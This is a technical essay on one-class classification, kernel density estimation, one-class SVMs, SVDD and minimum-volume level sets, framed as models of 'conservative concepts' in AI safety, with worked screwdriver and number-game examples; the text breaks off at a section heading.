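# One-class classification and novelty detection as models of conservative concepts

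## Conservative concepts and learning from positive examples alone

One-class classification is a type of machine learning in which a program learns to recognise members of a category using only examples of that category. It is needed for jobs like machine monitoring. An airline can easily record healthy jet engines, but to collect a full set of faulty recordings it would have to wreck engines in every possible way. So the program learns only from recordings of healthy engines, draws a boundary around their measurements, and raises an alarm when a new recording falls outside it. The task is also called novelty detection, outlier detection or anomaly detection.

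AI safety researchers met a similar problem when they considered using examples to tell a powerful system what to make. They worried that the system would learn a category so broad that it included something absurd or dangerous. They call a suitably narrow category a conservative concept. It covers the intended instances, including ones not among the examples, and accepts as little else as possible. One-class classifiers are the oldest working models of this idea. How well they model it depends on whether their boundaries lie close around the examples and on what that requires of the data.

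### Rules that fit the examples and still go wrong

The Arbital article *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the problem with a guessing game. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits these answers, but so does "odd numbers from 3 to 19", which accepts far fewer numbers. "Primes from 3 to 19" is narrower still and a little more complicated. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest rule that fits, but it is useless because no new number can qualify.

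The first rule could be adequate for an ordinary classifier. If the numbers it classifies in use resemble its training data, they will seldom include −1 or 9^999, both of which are odd. The rule causes problems when a system treats it as a target and searches for whatever satisfies it most easily. One early proposal for giving an AI good goals was to train it on smiling faces. The classic objection is that the system might turn all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces, because it could make many more of those than complete smiling people.

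*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a general reason to expect this, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables that describe an outcome, the system will often push the others to extreme values because nothing constrains them, and one of those variables may be something people care about.

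In Arbital's burrito example, someone shows an AI five burritos and five other objects and asks for a burrito. The simplest rule that separates the two groups has no clause about poison, unless one of the five other objects was a poisoned burrito. If someone adds a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples, the system might avoid botulinum but still use ricin, and adding ricin to the negative examples would not rule out radioactive iodine-131. Nobody can list every way for a burrito to go wrong, and a conservative concept is attractive because it would not require such a list. The five good burritos happen to contain no poison of any kind, so a rule that stays close to them in every respect excludes even poisons that no one thought of. The rule must still admit a sixth burrito with different molecules, and it must concern burritos rather than pictures of burritos.

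Taylor and colleagues illustrate the need for conservative concepts with screwdrivers. A system is given 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, in the simplest case as detailed 3D scans, and must make a screwdriver. They want it to make a fairly average one. The simplest concept of a screwdriver may include extremely tiny ones, which may be cheaper and easier to produce. The smallest possible concept includes only the 10,000 originals, and since the system cannot duplicate any of those to the precision of the scan, it may report that it cannot make a screwdriver. They therefore want a concept that is neither as simple nor as small as possible.

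It also finds problems with several existing techniques. One could train an ordinary classifier and build the object that it labels "screwdriver" with the highest confidence, but such objects tend to be weird cases that were missing from the training set, and adding some of these cases with correct labels still leaves others out. One could train a generator to make objects that a second program cannot tell from real examples, but a system may detect differences that it cannot reproduce, such as shades of paint that it has no means of mixing. Taylor and colleagues thought that good anomaly detection would usefully extend many of these methods, and pointed to Siddiqui and colleagues' theory of rare-pattern detection.

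They were not sure, though, that conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning that a single property matches the intuition. This doubt is more serious than its brief mention in the agenda suggests, because "as little else as possible" has no definite meaning until we specify how to measure the "else", and different measures lead to different concepts.

### How positive examples can narrow a concept

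If the category really were all odd numbers, it would be a bit of a coincidence for all four positive examples to fall below 20. Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, turned this thought into a formula. Assume that the examples are random draws from the concept itself, with every member equally likely. A concept with |h| members then gives n examples the likelihood 1/|h|ⁿ if it contains them all, and zero otherwise. Among the concepts that fit, smaller ones therefore gain on larger ones, and they gain exponentially as examples accumulate. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Here is what it implies for the number game, if the odd numbers stop at 99 so that the first rule has a finite size:

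| Rule | Numbers it accepts | Likelihood of the four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers from 1 to 99 | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1 in 2,401 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

Four positive examples alone favour the second rule over the first by a factor of about 950. But they favour the bare list of examples most of all, and that list is useless because it excludes every new case. Likelihood therefore has to be balanced by something else, such as a prior preference for simple rules.

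The calculation also depends heavily on how the examples were chosen. In Arbital's game the learner picks the numbers and the other player labels them, so the positive examples are not random draws from the concept. Tenenbaum points out that every concept that fits then gets the same likelihood, and further examples do not tighten the boundary. The table holds only if someone drew the four numbers at random from the category. Most one-class methods need a similar assumption, and users seldom check it.

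Tenenbaum also tested the idea on people. Six subjects saw dots on a screen, were told these were random examples from a rectangle of "healthy" cholesterol and insulin levels, and had to guess the rectangle. They drew it somewhat larger than the spread of the dots. The margin grew when the dots were further apart and shrank when there were more of them, as the size principle predicts. A learner who always picks the smallest rectangle around the dots would leave no margin. The evidence is limited to six people and one toy task, but it suggests that people take the middle course Taylor and colleagues wanted, at least with rectangles.

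### Six screwdrivers on a line

A program could learn the concept "screwdriver" from the lengths of six screwdrivers: 10, 11, 12, 13, 20 and 21 cm. These six are the positive examples, the training items known to belong to the concept. A one-class classifier is a rule, learned from positive examples alone, for accepting or rejecting items. Its accepted region is the set of all possible items it accepts, which here is a set of lengths. Rejecting a 16 cm screwdriver would be a false rejection, and accepting a 12 cm pencil would be a false acceptance. The classifier's coverage is the probability that it accepts a new positive example, so its false rejection rate is one minus its coverage.

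A concept learned from positive examples alone usually has to exclude some possible members. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about 95% of its probability between −1.96 and 1.96, but its density is above zero everywhere, so a region that included every possible member would be the whole line. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) uses this example to explain the concentration assumption, which is that most members lie in a small region, even if a few lie far away. A detector that rejects whatever is rare will tend to reject those few members. For example, a cat detector of this kind will tend to reject the LaPerm, a rare breed.

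To find where the members concentrate, a program can estimate their probability density. Kernel density estimation does this without assuming any particular shape for the distribution. As Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, describes it, the method smooths each example into a small bump and adds up the bumps:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_i}{h}\right)$$

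Here X₁ to Xₙ are the examples and d is the number of measurements per item, which is 1 for the screwdrivers. The kernel K is the shape of the bump, often a Gaussian bell curve, and the bandwidth h is its width. With Gaussian bumps and a bandwidth of 1 cm, the estimated density is about 0.156 per centimetre at 11 cm, 0.107 at 20 cm, and 0.0003 at 16.5 cm, in the middle of the gap.

If we accept every length at which the estimate is at least 0.05, the accepted region has two pieces, from about 9 to 14 cm and from about 19 to 22 cm, 8 cm in all. A region like this, containing every point where the density is at least a given value, is called a density level set. According to the estimate, it covers 88% of screwdrivers, though six examples are little evidence for that figure.

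Chen notes that the choice of bandwidth matters much more than the choice of kernel, which makes little difference. With a bandwidth of 0.1 cm and the same threshold, the region splits into six intervals, each a little under half a centimetre wide. It then excludes a screwdriver of 11.5 cm, which is the same problem as with the "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" rule. With a bandwidth of 5 cm, the estimate is higher at 16.5 cm (0.052) than at 20 cm (0.039), so no level set can accept the 20 cm screwdriver without also accepting the gap, where there are no examples.

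How small could the region be? That depends on the reference measure, the yardstick for the size of a region, which is usually ordinary volume in the chosen measurements. On a line, volume is just length. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, define the minimum-volume set for a coverage α as

$$G^*_\alpha = \arg\min_G \{\mu(G) : P(G) \ge \alpha\}$$

where P is the distribution of positive examples and μ is the reference measure. In words, it is the smallest region that has at least the coverage α. A region is tight if it has little more volume than the smallest region with the same coverage. The single interval from 9 to 22 cm has an estimated coverage of 94% and a length of 13 cm. Two pieces, from 8.6 to 14.4 and from 18.6 to 22.4 cm, reach the same coverage with 9.6 cm. So the single interval is not tight, although it contains all six examples and looks like a perfectly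 sensible guess.

Every density level set is a minimum-volume set, but Scott and Nowak note that some minimum-volume sets are not level sets. This happens where the density is flat. If the density is constant from 0 to 1 and zero elsewhere, any nine tenths of that interval is a smallest region with 90% coverage, but a level set must include the whole interval or none of it. The minimum-volume set for 90% coverage also stays the same when the units change from centimetres to millimetres, while a density threshold of 0.05 per centimetre has to be changed to 0.005 per millimetre.

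Changing units doesn't affect which region is smallest, but changing how size is measured (the reference measure) can. In centimetres, the stretch from 9 to 14 is five thirds as long as the stretch from 19 to 22, but on a logarithmic scale it is about three times as long, so a program looking for the smallest region will trade the two off differently. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) argue in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that the reference measure and the threshold together define what an anomaly is. Many popular algorithms implicitly use a uniform reference measure.

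### Volume as a stand-in for false acceptances

Positive examples can be used to estimate only the rate of false rejection. If 12 of 100 held-out screwdrivers fall outside the accepted region, the estimated rate is 12%, but testing more screwdrivers won't show how many pencils the rule wrongly accepts. A rule that accepts every object has no false rejections, so a program that minimised the only error it could measure would learn to accept everything.

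A heavy penalty on false acceptances doesn't guarantee a conservative concept, because it applies only to errors on the training data. A commenter on Arbital's page suggested that a conservative concept is just what a classifier learns when false acceptances are penalized, say, a hundred times as much as false rejections, and complexity is penalized too. But in the number game, "all odd numbers" correctly rejects 4, 14 and 28, so it makes no false acceptances in the training data and incurs no penalty for them, however large the multiplier. A reply on the page points out that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about, so they may not contain the information needed to settle what the user meant.

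The usual remedy is to let volume stand in for the missing error. Steinwart and colleagues work out exactly what this amounts to. Let Q be the distribution of members, and pretend that non-members are random draws from the reference measure μ, scaled so that its total is 1. For a density threshold ρ, the quantity to minimise is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+\rho}\,Q(\text{rejected}) + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,\mu(\text{accepted})$$

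Held-out positive examples give an estimate of the first term. We can compute the second term without examples because μ is known. The region that minimizes R is the level set where the density of Q relative to μ exceeds ρ, so this level set is the best possible classifier if non-members follow μ.

How many other objects a region accepts depends on where those objects lie. If the other objects in the workshop were spread evenly between 0 and 40 cm, the 8 cm region would accept 20% of them, and the single 13 cm interval would accept 32.5%. If they are all pencils of 15 to 18 cm, the first region accepts none and the second accepts all of them. If they are all pencil stubs of 10 to 13 cm, both regions accept all of them, so the tighter boundary doesn't help. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* calls the assumption that anomalies are spread evenly a default uninformative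 prior. This is reasonable when nothing is known about the anomalies, but it can still mislead. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that the intuition behind the assumption did not seem to carry over to deep neural networks for images when the anomalies were natural images.

Conservative concepts face a further difficulty because a system that searches for the acceptable object that best meets its objective does not sample at random. It can go straight to the worst point in the accepted region, however little volume that point takes up. Shrinking the region removes many such points but does not guarantee removing all of them. According to Arbital, even a simple and conservative concept might still include some dangerous instances under enough optimisation pressure.

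### Evidence about tightness

It is hard to check whether a learner has met even the modest goal of finding the right level set. The natural score for a learned region is the volume on which it disagrees with the true level set. Steinwart and colleagues knew of no method that estimates this score from positive test examples with guaranteed accuracy, and they strongly believed that none can exist. Evidence about the region's tightness therefore has to come from something other than positive test examples.

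A theorem can bound both the coverage and the volume of the learned region for every distribution that meets its conditions. One common condition is that the examples are independent draws from the distribution on which the detector will be used, which may not be true of five burritos from one kitchen.

In an experiment on synthetic data, the researcher chooses the distribution and so can compute the smallest region with a given coverage and compare its volume with that of the learned region. The result holds for that distribution, and how far it extends to others is a matter of judgement.

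Benchmarks use real data with labelled anomalies and usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal item. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not measure where the detector's boundary lies or how much of the space it accepts. A detector can therefore have an AUC of 1 and still, at any threshold its users would choose, accept a huge region that happens to contain none of the benchmark's anomalies.

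## One-class support vector machines and support vector data description

The one-class support vector machine and support vector data description (SVDD) draw a boundary around the positive examples without first estimating their density. Both derive from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two labelled classes with the widest possible margin. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999; journal version by Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001) extended that classifier to data without labels. Tax and Duin proposed SVDD in *Support Vector Data Description* (2004). The one-class support vector machine fits a plane and SVDD fits a ball, but with the most common kernel they accept exactly the same items.

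### A plane between the examples and the origin

Both methods map each item x to a point Φ(x) in another space, usually one with many more dimensions. A kernel k makes this practical, because k(x, y) equals the inner product Φ(x)·Φ(y), and the program needs only these inner products and never the mapped points themselves. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

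where h is the bandwidth. This is the same bell-shaped bump as in kernel density estimation, except that its height is always 1.

Under this kernel, an item's similarity to itself is 1, so every mapped item lies at distance 1 from the origin. All similarities are positive, so any two mapped items are less than a right angle apart. The examples therefore lie together on one part of a sphere. An item unlike any of them has a similarity of nearly 0 to each, so its mapped point is almost at right angles to all of theirs. A plane that separates the examples from the origin, which serves as a substitute for the missing negative examples, will tend to leave such an item on the origin's side.

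The plane consists of all points z with w·z = b, and it lies at distance b/‖w‖ from the origin. Platt and colleagues choose it by solving

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i-b\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i)\ge b-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0$$

The plane lies farther from the origin when ‖w‖ is small and b is large. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the plane, and the parameter ν, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily slack is penalized.

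To solve this, attach a multiplier aᵢ ≥ 0 to each of the first constraints and βᵢ ≥ 0 to each of the second:

$$L=\tfrac12\|w\|^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i\xi_i-b-\sum_i a_i\big(w\cdot\Phi(x_i)-b+\xi_i\big)-\sum_i\beta_i\xi_i$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to w, ξᵢ and b to zero gives three conditions:

$$w=\sum_i a_i\Phi(x_i),\qquad a_i=\frac{1}{\nu n}-\beta_i,\qquad \sum_i a_i=1$$

Since βᵢ can't be negative, no aᵢ can exceed 1/(νn). When we put these conditions back into L, everything cancels except −½‖w‖². That leaves the dual problem:

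$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,k(x_i,x_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le a_i\le\frac{1}{\nu n},\ \ \sum_i a_i=1$$

The multipliers have turned into weights that add up to 1, and w is a weighted average of the mapped examples. The dual problem is to find the average that lies closest to the origin when no example may have more than a fixed share of the weight. Platt and colleagues solve it by adjusting two weights at a time, which keeps the total at 1. The program then accepts a new item x if

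$$\sum_i a_i\,k(x_i,x)\ \ge\ b$$

The left side is the item's score. Only the examples with weights above zero, called support vectors, determine the boundary. An example whose weight is strictly between zero and the cap lies on the boundary, so its score gives the value of b.

### What ν controls

With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, each weight can be at most 1/(0.05 × 1,000) = 0.02. Every training example that the classifier rejects has the full weight of 0.02, and the weights add up to 1, so it can reject at most 50 training examples. There must also be at least 50 support vectors, since fewer than 50 weights of at most 0.02 can't add up to 1. So ν is an upper limit on the share of training examples outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share of support vectors.

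This makes ν easier to choose than most tuning parameters. A user who can tolerate one false alarm in twenty sets it to 0.05. However, the limit applies to the training examples, and the user cares about new ones. According to *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015), the coverage of the region converges to 1 − ν as the number of examples grows, so one way to get a given coverage is to set ν to one minus that coverage. With enough data and a suitable fixed kernel, this can give the right coverage, but the region may still be much larger than necessary.

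### The smallest soft ball

SVDD puts a ball with centre c and radius R around the mapped examples, and lets some of them fall outside at a price C:

$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\xi}\ R^2+C\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\Phi(x_i)-c\|^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge0$$

With multipliers aᵢ and βᵢ as before, we can group the terms of the Lagrangian like this:

$$L=R^2\Big(1-\sum_i a_i\Big)+\sum_i\xi_i\,(C-a_i-\beta_i)+\sum_i a_i\|\Phi(x_i)-c\|^2$$

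For C > 1/n, we can treat R² as a variable free to take any value, and the first bracket must then be zero, or L would have no minimum. The second must be zero for the same reason. The weights therefore add up to 1 again, and none exceeds C. The best centre is the weighted average Σaᵢ Φ(xᵢ), and substituting it gives the dual problem

$$\max_a\ \sum_i a_i\,k(x_i,x_i)-\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,k(x_i,x_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le a_i\le C,\ \ \sum_i a_i=1$$

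The program accepts x if its mapped point lies within the ball:

$$k(x,x)-2\sum_i a_i\,k(x_i,x)+\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,k(x_i,x_j)\ \le\ R^2$$

When k(x, x) is the same for every item, as it is for the Gaussian kernel, the first sum in the dual is constant whatever the weights are. SVDD then only has to minimise the double sum, as the one-class support vector machine does. With C = 1/(νn) the constraints match as well, so the two methods find the same weights. In the acceptance rule, only the middle term still depends on x, so SVDD also compares Σaᵢ k(xᵢ, x) with a constant. The support vectors on the boundary fix that constant, which equals b. Geometrically, the mapped items all lie on a sphere, and a ball and a plane can cut the same cap off it.

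With other kernels the methods can differ a great deal. For example, both can be trained on the six screwdrivers of 10, 11, 12, 13, 20 and 21 cm, with the plain product k(x, y) = xy as the kernel and no rejections allowed. The one-class support vector machine then puts all its weight on the shortest screwdriver and accepts every length from 10 cm up, with no upper limit. SVDD puts its centre at 15.5 cm and accepts lengths from 10 to 21 cm, which is much better but still includes the gap between 13 and 20 cm.

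### Corrections to the SVDD problem

In *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, Chang, Lee and Lin set out to fix gaps in the usual derivation of SVDD's dual. Tax and Duin differentiated with respect to R and obtained R(1 − Σaᵢ) = 0, but this forces the weights aᵢ to sum to 1 only if R is nonzero. The problem also isn't convex in R, so a local optimum may not be global. Chang and colleagues avoid both difficulties by using R² as the variable instead, a change they take from earlier work.

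That earlier work assumed that the radius is positive, but Chang and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. They prove that for C > 1/n the constraint R² ≥ 0 can be dropped, because the optimal solution satisfies it anyway. They also prove strong duality, meaning that the original problem and its dual have the same optimal value. Earlier papers had converted solutions of one into solutions of the other without checking that strong duality holds.

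If C is below 1/n, n weights of at most C can't add up to 1, so the dual has no solution. Some users of the group's software ran into this. The original problem still has a solution, but it is useless. Reducing R² by one unit raises the slack penalty by at most nC, which is less than one, so shrinking the ball always lowers the objective. The radius ends up at zero, the centre is the plain average of the mapped examples, and the classifier rejects everything that does not map exactly onto that average. With 1,000 examples, this happens whenever C is below 0.001. At the other extreme, every C above 1 gives the same result as forbidding slack.

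Even in the normal range, the radius isn't always unique. Chang and colleagues give the example of four points on a line, at −2, −1, 1 and 2, with C = ½. The best centre is 0. A ball of radius 1 leaves two points outside with a slack of 3 each, so the objective is 1 + ½(3 + 3) = 4. A ball of radius 2 has no slack and also gives 4, as does every radius in between. One optimal solution therefore rejects half of the examples, while another rejects none and accepts an interval twice as long. In such cases, their software uses the middle of the range of optimal R² values, which here gives a radius of about 1.6. They also prove that squaring the slacks in the objective makes the radius unique, though this changes the problem slightly.

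### How the kernel shapes the boundary

For the six screwdrivers, the accepted region depends strongly on the bandwidth. The table gives the regions that a one-class support vector machine accepts with a Gaussian kernel and ν = 0.1, which is too small to allow any of the six examples to be rejected. SVDD gives the same regions.

| Bandwidth | Accepted lengths | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm | The six lengths themselves | Practically 0 cm |
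| 1 cm | 10–11, 12–13 and 20–21 cm | 3 cm |
| 2 cm | 10–13 and 20–21 cm | 4 cm |
| 5 cm | 10–21 cm | 11 cm |

With a bandwidth of 0.1 cm, each example is similar almost only to itself, so the double sum in the dual is nearly Σaᵢ². Equal weights minimise this sum, and the score becomes the average of the kernels centred on the examples, which is a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor. The score is also this average at any bandwidth if ν = 1, because the weights must sum to 1 and each is capped at 1/n.

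A kernel density estimate can be a good basis for a boundary, but at 0.1 cm the threshold b is a problem. All six examples lie on the boundary, so b equals the score of an example, and a new screwdriver can score that high only if it has the same length as an old one. The classifier therefore accepts all its training examples but rejects almost every new one. This is the rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" again, and it satisfies the limit set by ν.

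A very wide Gaussian leads to a plain ball. When h is large compared with the distances between examples, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2h². Putting this into the dual and using the fact that the weights add up to 1 gives

$$\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,k(x_i,x_j)\approx 1-\frac{1}{h^2}\Big(\sum_i a_i\|x_i\|^2-\Big\|\sum_i a_ix_i\Big\|^2\Big)$$

Making the left side small requires making the bracket large, and the bracket is SVDD's dual objective for the original, unmapped data. On a line a ball is an interval, and for the screwdrivers a bandwidth of 5 cm is already enough to produce the interval from 10 to 21 cm, with only its two end points as support vectors. The accepted region is nearly three times as long at 5 cm as at 2 cm, but nothing in the optimisation problem favours 2 cm over 5 cm.

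None of these regions extends below 10 cm or above 21 cm. All the bumps decrease beyond the outermost support vector, so in one dimension, if no training examples are rejected, the boundary runs through the shortest and longest examples. The chance that the next screwdriver is shorter or longer than all six is 2/7, assuming independent draws from a continuous distribution. The average false rejection rate is therefore at least about 29% at every bandwidth, even though the rate on the training data is zero. Tenenbaum's subjects, who left a margin around the dots, would have done better here. A one-class support vector machine leaves such a margin only if someone lowers the threshold after training.

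A large number of support vectors can be a sign of false rejections. Suppose we train a classifier on n + 1 examples, then retrain it without one of them, keeping C the same. If the missing example was not a support vector, the boundary does not move and the classifier accepts it. Only support vectors can be rejected when left out, so the average false rejection rate after training on n examples is at most the expected share of support vectors among n + 1. If every example is a support vector, as at 0.1 cm, that limit is 100%.

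Tax and Duin also tried polynomial kernels, (x·y + 1) raised to some power, and these accepted large empty regions. A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the six numbers are temperatures in degrees Celsius instead of lengths, and use SVDD with the power 2 and no rejections. The smallest ball around the mapped examples has the points for 10 and 21 degrees at opposite ends of a diameter. An item x falls inside it if

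$$(x-10)(x-21)(x^2+31x+212)\le 0$$

This is true between 10 and 21 degrees, but also between about −20.8 and −10.2 degrees. The classifier therefore accepts a range of freezing temperatures that is almost as wide as the real range and far from every example. This happens because the kernel depends partly on the square of x, and squaring discards the sign. With higher powers, the examples with the largest values also dominate. At the power 6, the similarity of 21 to itself is about 7,000 times that of 10 to itself. A Gaussian kernel doesn't have this problem, because its value falls to zero far from the examples.

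### Recognising zeros

Platt and colleagues tested the one-class support vector machine on scanned handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. They trained it on zeros only, with a Gaussian kernel, and then showed it new zeros and the other nine digits. Their 1999 technical report gives these results:

| ν | New zeros accepted | Other digits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 0% |
| 5% | 91% | 7% |

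The program, trained only on zeros, rejected every other digit, but in that setting it also rejected more than half of the real zeros. The false rejection rates of 56% and 9% are both somewhat above ν, which limits rejections only in the training data.

Whether 7% is a low rate of false acceptance depends on how common the other digits are. If all ten digits were equally common, the second classifier would accept 91 zeros and 63 other digits out of every 1,000 digits, so about two in five accepted items would not be zeros. The test also includes only handwritten digits. Each image has 256 pixels, and most possible images of that size don't look like any digit, so these figures are weak evidence that the region is tight.

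### What the theorems guarantee

Platt and colleagues proved a bound on false rejections. It limits the probability that a new example falls outside a slightly enlarged region, which one gets by lowering the threshold b a little. The smaller the enlargement, the weaker the bound. The bound does not limit the region's volume. Platt and colleagues say that they do not seek the minimum-volume region, and they call their theory incomplete. They keep the length of w small, which gives a simple boundary in the mapped space but does not necessarily give a small region in the original space.

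Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, filled part of this gap. Researchers already knew that the share of examples in the region converges to the intended value, but not whether the region itself converges to one of minimum volume. Vert and Vert rescale the score so that the machine's own boundary lies where it equals 1, and write the problem as

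$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,\,1-f(x_i)\big)+\lambda\|f\|^2$$

Here f(x) is the score of x, and λ plays the role of ν. With enough data, each value of one corresponds to a value of the other. The norm ‖f‖ depends on the kernel, and the proof relies on the fact that ‖f‖² approaches the ordinary integral of f(x)² as the bandwidth shrinks to zero.

With unlimited data, the problem then splits into a separate one for each point x, where p(x) is the density. One has to choose f(x) to minimise

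$$p(x)\max\big(0,\,1-f(x)\big)+\lambda f(x)^2$$

When f(x) is below 1, the derivative is −p(x) + 2λf(x), so the best choice is f(x) = p(x)/(2λ). If the density is above 2λ, this value would exceed 1, and the best choice is 1, because the first term is already zero there and a higher score would only increase the second. The score therefore converges to the density divided by 2λ, capped at 1, so the support vector machine estimates the density wherever it is below 2λ.

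One can therefore recover a density level set, the region where the density is at least t, by accepting every item with f(x) ≥ t/2λ. Vert and Vert prove that, for every t strictly between 0 and 2λ, the excess mass of the accepted region converges to the highest possible value. The excess mass of a region G is P(G) − t × volume(G), the probability it covers minus a penalty for its size. Maximising it amounts to minimising the risk that Steinwart and colleagues defined by treating non-members as if they were spread evenly, and Vert and Vert treat them the same way in their proof.

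The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from a distribution with a bounded density, and that all possible items lie within a bounded region. The level 2λ must be below the highest density. The density must also meet a mild continuity condition, which even densities with sudden jumps can satisfy. The bandwidth must shrink as the number of examples grows, but not too fast. The proof uses a bandwidth of n^(−1/(4d)), where d is the number of measurements per item.

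The restriction to levels below 2λ matters because 2λ is the level of the machine's own boundary, where f(x) = 1. Suppose that the lengths of some parts lie between 0 and 3 cm, with a density of 0.5 per centimetre in the first centimetre, 0.3 in the second and 0.2 in the third. The smallest region with 80% coverage is the first two centimetres, and the obvious setting for finding it is ν = 0.2. In the limit, ν equals the area under the density once it is capped at 2λ, so 3 × 2λ = 0.2 and 2λ is about 0.067. The density is higher than this everywhere between 0 and 3 cm, so the limiting score is 1 for all the parts and does not distinguish the rarest lengths from the most common. Which parts score just under 1 depends on small errors in the learned function.

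With ν = 0.7, however, 2λ is 0.25, and the limiting score is 1 in the first two centimetres and 0.8 in the third. A threshold of 0.9 correctly picks out the first two centimetres. Someone who doesn't know the density could find such a threshold by lowering it until the classifier accepts 80% of a held-out set. So the theorem supports training with a fairly large ν and moving the boundary afterwards, but not the simpler method of setting ν to one minus the coverage and using the resulting boundary. It also doesn't apply to a bandwidth that stays fixed as the data grow.

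Vert and Vert also bound the speed of convergence. The bound's rate is always slower than 1/√n, and it gets slower with every added dimension. For a density that is constant inside a ball and zero outside, the bound on their measure of error shrinks roughly like n^(−2/(4+3d)). Halving it takes about 11 times as many examples when there is one measurement per item, and about 130,000 times as many when there are ten. The method may do better than its bound, but the bandwidth in the proof suggests the same difficulty, because it also shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. With the 256 pixels of a handwritten digit, going from a thousand examples to a billion would reduce the bandwidth only from 0.993 to 0.980.

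## Theorems on density level sets and minimum-volume sets

Vert and Vert judged the one-class support vector machine by how closely it approximates a density level set. A short argument shows why this is the right standard for tightness. Statisticians have also developed more direct ways to estimate level sets. For several of these methods, they have worked out how fast the error shrinks as the number of examples grows.

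### Why a level set is the smallest region of its coverage

Let p be the density of the positive examples, μ the reference measure, and L the level set where p is at least λ. Let G be any other region whose coverage is at least that of L. The two regions may overlap, so we only need to compare the parts they don't share. Write G∖L for the part of G outside L, and L∖G for the part of L outside G. Then

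$$\lambda\,\mu(G\setminus L)\ \ge\ P(G\setminus L)\ \ge\ P(L\setminus G)\ \ge\ \lambda\,\mu(L\setminus G)$$

The first inequality holds because the density is below λ everywhere outside L. The second holds because G covers at least as much probability as L, and the third because the density is at least λ everywhere inside L. So G∖L has at least as much volume as L∖G, and therefore G has at least as much as L. Replacing part of a level set with a region outside it cannot reduce the total volume without also reducing coverage.

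The same exchange argument proves the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about deciding which of two distributions an item came from. For a given rate of one kind of error, the best test compares the ratio of the two densities with a threshold. Here the second distribution is the reference measure, and p is the ratio.

Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, give an exact formula for what a wrong region loses. No region has a higher excess mass (coverage minus λ times volume) than L, and the shortfall of any other region G is

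$$\int_{L\,\triangle\,G}|p(x)-\lambda|\,d\mu(x)$$

where L△G, the symmetric difference, consists of all points that lie in one region but not the other. Each misplaced point counts in proportion to how far its density is from the threshold. Take the parts from the previous section, with densities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per centimetre in three successive centimetres, and a threshold of 0.25. The first two centimetres have an excess mass of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Adding the third lowers it to 0.25, and the loss of 0.05 is the gap between 0.2 and 0.25 over one centimetre.

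A level set therefore solves three different problems. In *Cube root weak convergence of empirical estimators of a density level set*, Berthet and Einmahl (2020) imagine three statisticians looking for the same region, L. The first knows the threshold and maximises excess mass, the second knows the coverage and minimises volume, and the third knows the volume and maximises coverage. All three would find L if they knew the true distribution.

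### Flat densities and missing densities

By this argument, no region with the same coverage is smaller than L, but another region may be equally small where the density is flat. According to Scott and Nowak, minimum-volume sets with the same coverage can differ only at points where the density equals the threshold.

Flat stretches also make estimates unstable. Rigollet and Vert describe a density that equals 1/2 from 0 to 1 and is lower everywhere else, with a threshold of 1/2. The program accepts the whole interval if the estimated density is 0.001 too high and rejects all of it if the estimate is 0.001 too low. Even a smaller error would have the same effect. They propose shifting the threshold by slightly more than the likely error. Lowering it includes the flat stretch and raising it excludes the stretch, so someone who wants a conservative concept would raise it.

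A worse problem arises when the distribution has no density. Suppose that one of the measurements of a burrito is its botulinum content, and that this is exactly zero in every good burrito. All members then lie in a slice of the space of possible burritos, and the slice has no volume because it has zero thickness. Any part of the slice with enough coverage, including the whole slice, is therefore a minimum-volume set. Minimising volume excludes botulinum completely, as desired, but puts no limit on any other measurement, so a minimum-volume set can include a botulinum-free burrito two metres long.

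Steinwart and colleagues extend part of their theory to such cases by measuring both the members and the reference measure against a third distribution, such as an equal mixture of the two. The ratio of densities is then infinite on the slice, so the level set includes all the members at every threshold. The result is consistent, but it doesn't separate common burritos from rare ones, which would require a reference measure concentrated on the slice.

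### Balls and thresholded densities

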